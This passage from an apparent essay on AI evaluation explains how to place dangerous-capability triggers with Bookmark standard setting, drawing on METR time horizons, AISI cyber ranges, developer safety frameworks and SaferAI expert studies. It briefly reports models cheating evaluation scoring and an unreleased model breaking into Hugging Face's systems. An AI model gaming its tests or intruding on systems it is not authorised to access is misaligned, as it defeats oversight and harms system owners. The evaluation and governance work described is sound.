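The human times are uncertain too. METR averages only successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, though no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. Whether a model reaches a capability trigger of 20 hours, for example, could therefore depend on how METR treats failed human attempts. METR also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its visual interface than for software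 and research tasks.

### Attempts in tests of dangerous capability

Evaluators differ in how many runs they make and what they count as success. METR made about eight runs per task in its original study and now makes six, on a set of tasks that includes cybersecurity. It averages over the runs, so a model gets partial credit for a task it solves only once. CWE-bench's success rates are also averages, but a task counts as "never solved" only if all four of an agent's attempts fail. A task with a 5% success rate would be counted as never solved 81% of the time.

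The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published a much more demanding test in December 2026. Its Zero Energy range is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 finished runs for GPT-6 Astra.

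These results would be striking under any response probability, but 12 successes in a row do not quite establish RP80, because a model with a 78% chance of success per run would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time. Leaving out unfinished runs is reasonable if the equipment failed, but it would inflate the success rate if the model got stuck.

All the runs were also on one network, Zero Energy. Under the repeated-attempt reading, they are very good evidence that these models can reliably break into that network, but they are weaker evidence about what share of similarly protected networks the models could break into. In a Bookmark booklet, Zero Energy would be a single page, or a few pages if AISI scored the stages separately.

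AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. The network also had no active defenders, so the test measured what the models could do if nobody responded to their mistakes. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

What counts as one attempt is partly a convention. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's lasted 42.6 hours and cost $429. During a run, the models formed hypotheses, tested them and repaired their own tools, so one attempt contained many smaller ones. A shorter time limit could have turned some successes into failures. A booklet page should therefore state the number of runs and the limits on time and spending.

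Scoring errors also become more serious as k grows. If 1% of failed runs wrongly count as successes, then 60 failed runs have a 45% chance of producing at least one false success. An evaluator who treats a single success as proof of capability therefore needs to check that run especially carefully. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to look for runs in which a model cheated the scoring.

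### What each response probability would mean for a model

The usual response probabilities describe a fairly reliable model, and even RP50 makes success almost certain if the attempts are independent and the user can repeat them:

| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 5 | All 5 succeed | Successes in a row needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | Almost never | 1 |
| 50% (RP50) | 97% | 3% | 5 |
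| 67% (RP67) | 99.6% | 14% | 8 |
| 80% (RP80) | 99.97% | 33% | 14 |

(The last column gives the shortest unbroken run of successes that would happen no more than 5% of the time if the true chance were any lower.)

At RP50, a model is as likely to fail as to succeed on a single run, which is not enough for someone who gets only one chance. At RP67, it succeeds about twice as often as it fails. RP80 is closer to what people mean by dependable, but a model at that level would still complete ten such tasks in a row only 11% of the time. These levels make most sense for threats where the model has only one attempt or must act for a long time without a mistake.

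If an attacker can retry cheaply and recognise success, all three levels would set the trigger late. For example, a task with a difficulty of 1.3 and a discrimination of 1 has an ordinary RP67 location of 2.01. But a model at −1.64 already has a 5% chance of success per attempt, and so a 95% chance of at least one success in 60 independent attempts. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 60 attempts would come to about $10,000, which a criminal group could afford.

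Asking judges to allow for the extra attempts would probably work badly, since experiments with different response probabilities found that judges adjusted far too little. It would be better for analysts to choose k beforehand, based on the threat, and calculate each task's location for that many attempts. Measuring those locations directly by running 12 models 60 times on each of 50 tasks would take 36,000 runs and cost about $6 million at $168 per run. Most evaluators would have to make fewer runs and estimate the low probabilities with a statistical model, and the resulting locations would depend heavily on how independent the attempts are.

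## Placing a dangerous-capability trigger with an ordered set of tasks

A Bookmark panel for AI would need a written description of the capability that calls for safeguards. AI developers already publish such descriptions, but they rarely state which test results would show that a model has the capability.

### How developers word their triggers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective in July, defines several capability triggers by what people could do with a model. One covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential and use them. The trigger for new kinds of weapon applies if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use the model to do work that would require one of a few hundred world-leading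 specialists if the team had nothing better than the AI models of 2023. Because that baseline is fixed, the comparison does not shift as models improve.

Anthropic's trigger for automated research is more specific. A model reaches it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). A model also reaches it if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. A panel could look for tasks that represent a researcher's job, but no set of tasks could show that the pace of progress across the field had doubled.

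Anthropic does not fix the tests in advance, because it thinks it cannot yet specify them in great detail. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each trigger. It acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good argument, and would like third parties to judge the arguments eventually.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. In cybersecurity, OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership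 makes the final decision. Education boards divide the work similarly, but at OpenAI both groups belong to the company that wants to release the model.

That wording may change. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

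Two experts could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model is Critical, because "many" and "hardened" have no agreed meaning. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, argue that a capability threshold should be reasonably convenient to measure and correspond closely to a threat, and that it should be easy to tell from the results whether a model has crossed it. They want experts to argue about the threshold while designing the tests, not afterwards. A Bookmark panel would have to do this, because its members read the tasks and commit to a boundary before anyone tests the new model.

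### The Zero Energy result and OpenAI's rating

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was about to release. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach that level. AISI's Zero Energy results supported the rating three months later, so the test checked a rating that OpenAI had already given.

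Zero Energy fits some parts of OpenAI's wording better than others. It is one simulated network, so it cannot show that a model can break into many real systems. It is better evidence that a model can carry out a new attack on a hardened target. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's security design had been reviewed. But nobody was defending the network, so a judge who thinks a hardened target needs a security team could refuse to count it as one.

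Another judge might care more about how much time and money an attack takes. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. For a threat from ordinary criminals, those figures may matter more than whether the network met a strict definition of "hardened".

The result also gives only a rough idea of where Zero Energy belongs on a difficulty scale. Since GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and the Astra models always succeeded, its difficulty is probably somewhere between their abilities. An earlier range from the AI Security Institute (AISI), The Last Ones, gives more detail because it has 32 steps. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours, and reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.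 Several of those steps could have their own pages in the booklet. At RP50, Mythos Preview would fall short of the last page, although its three successes would be enough for someone who needed only one.

### Experts who linked tasks to harm

Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, have run an exercise similar to a bookmark exercise. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition problems. The tasks were ordered by difficulty, measured by how long the fastest human team had taken. For each task, the experts imagined a model that could solve it but nothing harder, then estimated the chance that a criminal group using the model would succeed in creating malware for an attack on a large company. The experts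 knew that forecasters in another study had put the chance without AI at 25%.

The two-hour workshop allowed 15 minutes per task: half for reading and a private estimate, then five minutes of discussion, then a revision. Of 20 experts invited, 11 accepted. Some dropped out, and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question. Five experts have estimates for every task, three in group A and two in group B:

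| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 25.5% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 45%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

The average estimate for the hardest task was 58%, but nobody's estimate was between 38% and 70%. Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that solved such competition problems would help them greatly. Group B thought that these problems are too isolated and tidy to show much about real malware, and that using a model well is itself a rare skill.

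Suppose a board decided that safeguards should apply once a model doubles the criminals' chance of success to 50%. Everyone in group A would put the trigger at the 244-minute task, while nobody in group B would put it anywhere in the set. The median judge belongs to group A, so the trigger would be at 244 minutes, but if one member of group A had agreed with group B, there would be no trigger.

The workshop also ran into familiar problems with bookmarks. Two experts thought that a model able to solve Unbreakable would help criminals less than one that could solve only Network Tools, although people had taken almost three times as long on Unbreakable. One of them explained that Unbreakable was more tedious but needed less creativity. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimates with each task because the tasks were in order of difficulty. Participants also asked whether "can solve"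 meant once or consistently, and in one attempt or several, and they made different assumptions when answering. Stating a response probability and a number of attempts would have settled these questions.

SaferAI's later study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate how AI would change these quantities for ransomware attacks on small companies.

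The full design called for 50 estimates per expert, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI capability. The researchers skipped steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed the results and estimated again.

The experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers and amounts of damage than about chances of success. For those quantities, disagreement grew as the tasks got harder, which is a concern for a trigger placed near the top of the scale. Disagreement about chances of success may have been smaller partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a damage estimate has no upper limit. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average did not always give wider ranges. The correlation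 between distance from the average and width of range averaged 0.38 and ran from 0.08 to 0.8 for individual experts.

The researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five experts. Its estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of numbers and damage were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the model's. A panel of simulated judges might therefore place a trigger too late, unless the human experts were too pessimistic.

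To use these estimates, the later study had to convert a benchmark score into a position in the task order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed 55% of Cybench, so the researchers treated the corresponding task, Labyrinth Linguist, as the hardest it could do. This resembles setting a cut score by counting booklet pages, because a model could reach the same score by failing some easy tasks and solving some hard ones. For their other benchmark, BountyBench, they took the order from four rankings by a language model, and one expert checked a sample. Calibrating on many models' results would give both the order and the model's position a firmer basis.

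Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. In both SaferAI studies, the researchers chose the task and the experts estimated the harm. The experts were not asked to place a bookmark, which would have meant starting from a description of the unacceptable capability and looking for the task that corresponds to it.

### A hypothetical exercise

In this invented example, a regulator wants to know when a model should trigger stronger cyber safeguards. Its description of the borderline model is:

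*With this model, a criminal group with ordinary computing skills and no security specialist has about one chance in ten of breaking into a 200-person company and locking its files for ransom. The group has a week and $1,000.*

The regulator also fixes the conditions. Safeguards are off, every model gets the same tools, and success means completing a task in a single attempt within set limits on time and spending. Suppose many models have already tried the eight tasks below, and that one ability accounts for their results. All the parameters are made up.

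| Page | Task | Discrimination a | Location at RP50 | Location at RP80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find a password left in public code | 1.0 | −1.20 | 0.19 |
| 2 | Break into a server through a known flaw | 1.2 | −0.50 | 0.66 |
| 3 | Turn an ordinary account into an administrator's | 1.4 | 0.10 | 1.09 |
| 4 | Move from one computer to the file server | 1.5 | 0.70 | 1.62 |
| 5 | Find an unknown flaw in a small web application | 1.6 | 1.10 | 1.97 |
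| 6 | Take over a network of ten computers | 1.3 | 2.30 | 3.37 |
| 7 | Do the same without setting off standard alarms | 1.2 | 2.80 | 3.96 |
| 8 | Find an unknown flaw in widely used server software | 1.0 | 3.60 | 4.99 |

Five judges read the tasks at RP50. One places the bookmark after page 4, arguing that criminals can buy access to a company and need help only once they are inside. Two stop after page 5, and the other two go on to page 6 because they don't believe a model could support a whole attack until it is fairly likely to take over a small network by itself.

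Under the common rule, the judges' cuts are 0.70, 1.10, 1.10, 2.30 and 2.30, and the median is 1.10. If the panel had used RP80 and left every bookmark in the same place, the median would be 1.97. Real judges move their bookmarks, but usually much too little. A judge who made no errors and intended a cut of 1.9 would stop after page 5 at RP50, for a recorded cut of 1.10, and after page 4 at RP80, for a recorded cut of 1.62.

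The gap after page 5 is a bigger problem here than at most points in a school test. A model takes over the ten-computer network 17% of the time at an ability of 1.10 and 50% of the time at 2.30. If one of the two judges who stopped after page 5 had stopped one page later, the median would have jumped from 1.10 to 2.30. The organisers should find more tasks for that gap before the next round. With new tasks at 1.5 and 1.9, a judge who accepted the easier one and rejected the harder one would place the boundary within a range of 0.4 instead of 1.2.

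Now suppose that a developer submits a new model before the organisers have found those tasks. The evaluators run it five times on each task, and from page 1 to page 8 it succeeds 5, 4, 5, 4, 4, 1, 0 and 0 times. Under the two-parameter model, its most likely ability is 1.49. The standard error is 0.32 if the attempts are independent, but 0.47 if attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.3. Using the larger error, and assuming that it follows a normal distribution and nothing else is known about the model, the chance that its true ability is above the cut is:

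| RP | Rule for the cut | Cut score | Chance that the model is above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Last task before the bookmark | 1.10 | 80% |
| 50% | Midpoint of the gap | 1.70 | 33% |
| 80% | Last task before the bookmark | 1.97 | 15% |
| 80% | Midpoint of the gap | 2.67 | Under 1% |

The bookmarks and the test results are the same in every row. The regulator therefore has to choose the RP and the rule before seeing the new model's results. Otherwise, a developer could reasonably suspect the regulator of choosing them to get the answer it wanted.

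A higher cut is less cautious for a capability trigger because it lets more capable models avoid the safeguards. This is the reverse of professional licensing, where a higher cut keeps out weaker candidates. The regulator can separately allow for its uncertainty about whether a model is above the cut. If failing to protect against a dangerous model is nine times as bad as imposing needless safeguards, the regulator should require safeguards whenever the chance that the model is above the cut exceeds 10%. Under this rule, the new model would need safeguards in every row except the last.

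These chances don't account for error in the cut. The five RP50 cuts have a standard deviation of 0.75, so even their mean would have a standard error of 0.33. A real trigger would need a larger panel than the panel of five in this example.

### What a bookmark would add

The main benefit is that other people could see what the trigger means. An outsider who disagrees with the invented cut can ask why finding an unknown flaw comes before the bookmark and taking over ten computers comes after it. With OpenAI's current wording, the outsider would first have to guess what the company means by "many" and "hardened".

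The exercise would also measure how much expert disagreement affects the trigger. The SaferAI workshop showed that experts who agree about what a model can do may still disagree widely about the consequences. If separate groups each placed a bookmark, the regulator could publish the range and ask for evidence on the question that divides them, such as how much help criminals need once they are inside a network.

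Calibration also has an advantage over difficulty labels. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports results on tasks labelled Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of Easy tasks, 30% of Medium, 39% of Hard and none of the Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on Hard tasks (17%) than on Medium (15%). Chance or a few unusual tasks could explain this, but a panel that relied on the labels might put its trigger in the wrong part of the booklet.

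A common scale could also outlast a particular test. AISI announced in April 2026 that a model had completed The Last Ones, and by December AISI had built the much harder Zero Energy, which two models had already solved. A trigger such as "completes The Last Ones" would not show where to set the cut on a new range. If some of the same models had mixed results on both ranges, evaluators could link the two scales and apply the same cut to the new tasks.

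### What it would leave unsolved

A panel still needs to know which tasks imply real harm, and it cannot learn this from item response theory. Group B's objection would be just as strong if the difficulty estimates for the Cybench tasks were perfect. Murray and colleagues think more competition problems would not help. They recommend tests that more closely resemble the real threat, such as uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without a model. A panel could check its cut score against such results, much as education researchers might check theirs by following pupils into the next grade.

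SaferAI's researchers have a broader objection to capability triggers. Without an estimate of the risk itself, nobody can show how much a safeguard reduces that risk or whether the safeguard is sufficient. Gekker and colleagues still prefer capability thresholds, because experts are more likely to agree about whether a model has reached one. The two approaches can be combined. A risk model could help to write the description of the borderline model, and the bookmark could turn that description into something an evaluator can test, though the hardest estimates would still have to be made at an earlier stage.

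A model's ability also depends on its tools, instructions and budget. AISI estimated how long a cyber task models can complete with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In the invented example, if better tools raised the new model's ability by 0.5, its estimate would rise from 1.49 to 1.99, past the midpoint cut of 1.70, without any change to the model itself. The regulator would have to retest models when tools improve, or leave a margin below the cut.

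Tasks also become outdated quickly. No model could complete AISI's expert-level cyber tasks before April 2025, but Claude Mythos Preview now succeeds on 73% of them. Progress has outpaced AISI's forecasts. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. Three months later, its estimate was 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. At that rate, if a panel took three months to recruit judges and hold its rounds, the tasks models could complete would become about 1.6 times as long in that time.

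The cut score describes a level of harm, so it need not move just because models improve, but it should move when changes in the world alter how much harm a given model could do. If most companies started using AI to watch their networks, the borderline model in the example would have to be better at avoiding detection to give criminals the same chance. If criminals became more skilled at using models, a weaker model might be enough.

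Leaked solutions are harder to deal with. A model that has memorised the solution to the task on page 6 will look more capable than it is, which could lead to unnecessary safeguards. Keeping the booklet secret reduces this risk but makes it much harder for outsiders to check what the trigger means. The regulator could publish retired tasks of similar difficulty, but judges and critics would have to trust that the secret tasks resemble them.

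### Matching tasks to levels, or listing forbidden ones

Judges would need descriptions of several levels to use item-descriptor matching. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* already divides cyber tasks into four levels, which correspond to a technical non-expert, an apprentice, a practitioner and an expert. If a judge matches pages 1 to 3 and page 5 of the invented booklet to "practitioner" and the other four pages to "expert", the mixed zone covers pages 4 and 5, so the midpoint cut is 0.90 at RP50 and 1.80 at RP80.

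Security specialists would probably find this easier than placing a bookmark, but human skill levels don't measure harm. A criminal group may already be able to hire a practitioner, or may be unable to cause serious damage even with an expert's help. The descriptions would have to refer to what attackers lack before judges could use them to place a trigger, and judges would then face the same question that divided the SaferAI workshop.

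A list of tasks that a model must not solve is simpler still, because it requires no scale, calibration or borderline model. Anyone can check whether a model has solved any of the tasks. The list also suits threats in which an attacker needs only one success.

However, a list becomes stricter as it gets longer or allows more attempts. Suppose the regulator lists pages 6, 7 and 8 and allows five attempts at each. A model with an ability of 0.5, which is below all five judges' RP50 cuts, has a 9%, 6% and 4% chance of success per attempt, respectively. If the attempts are independent, it has a 63% chance of solving at least one of the three tasks. Adding more forbidden tasks would catch even weaker models, although nobody had decided to lower the trigger.

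A list is also vulnerable to a single leaked or badly scored task. It would be more useful as an alarm that prompts evaluators to test the model on the whole booklet after its first success on a listed task.
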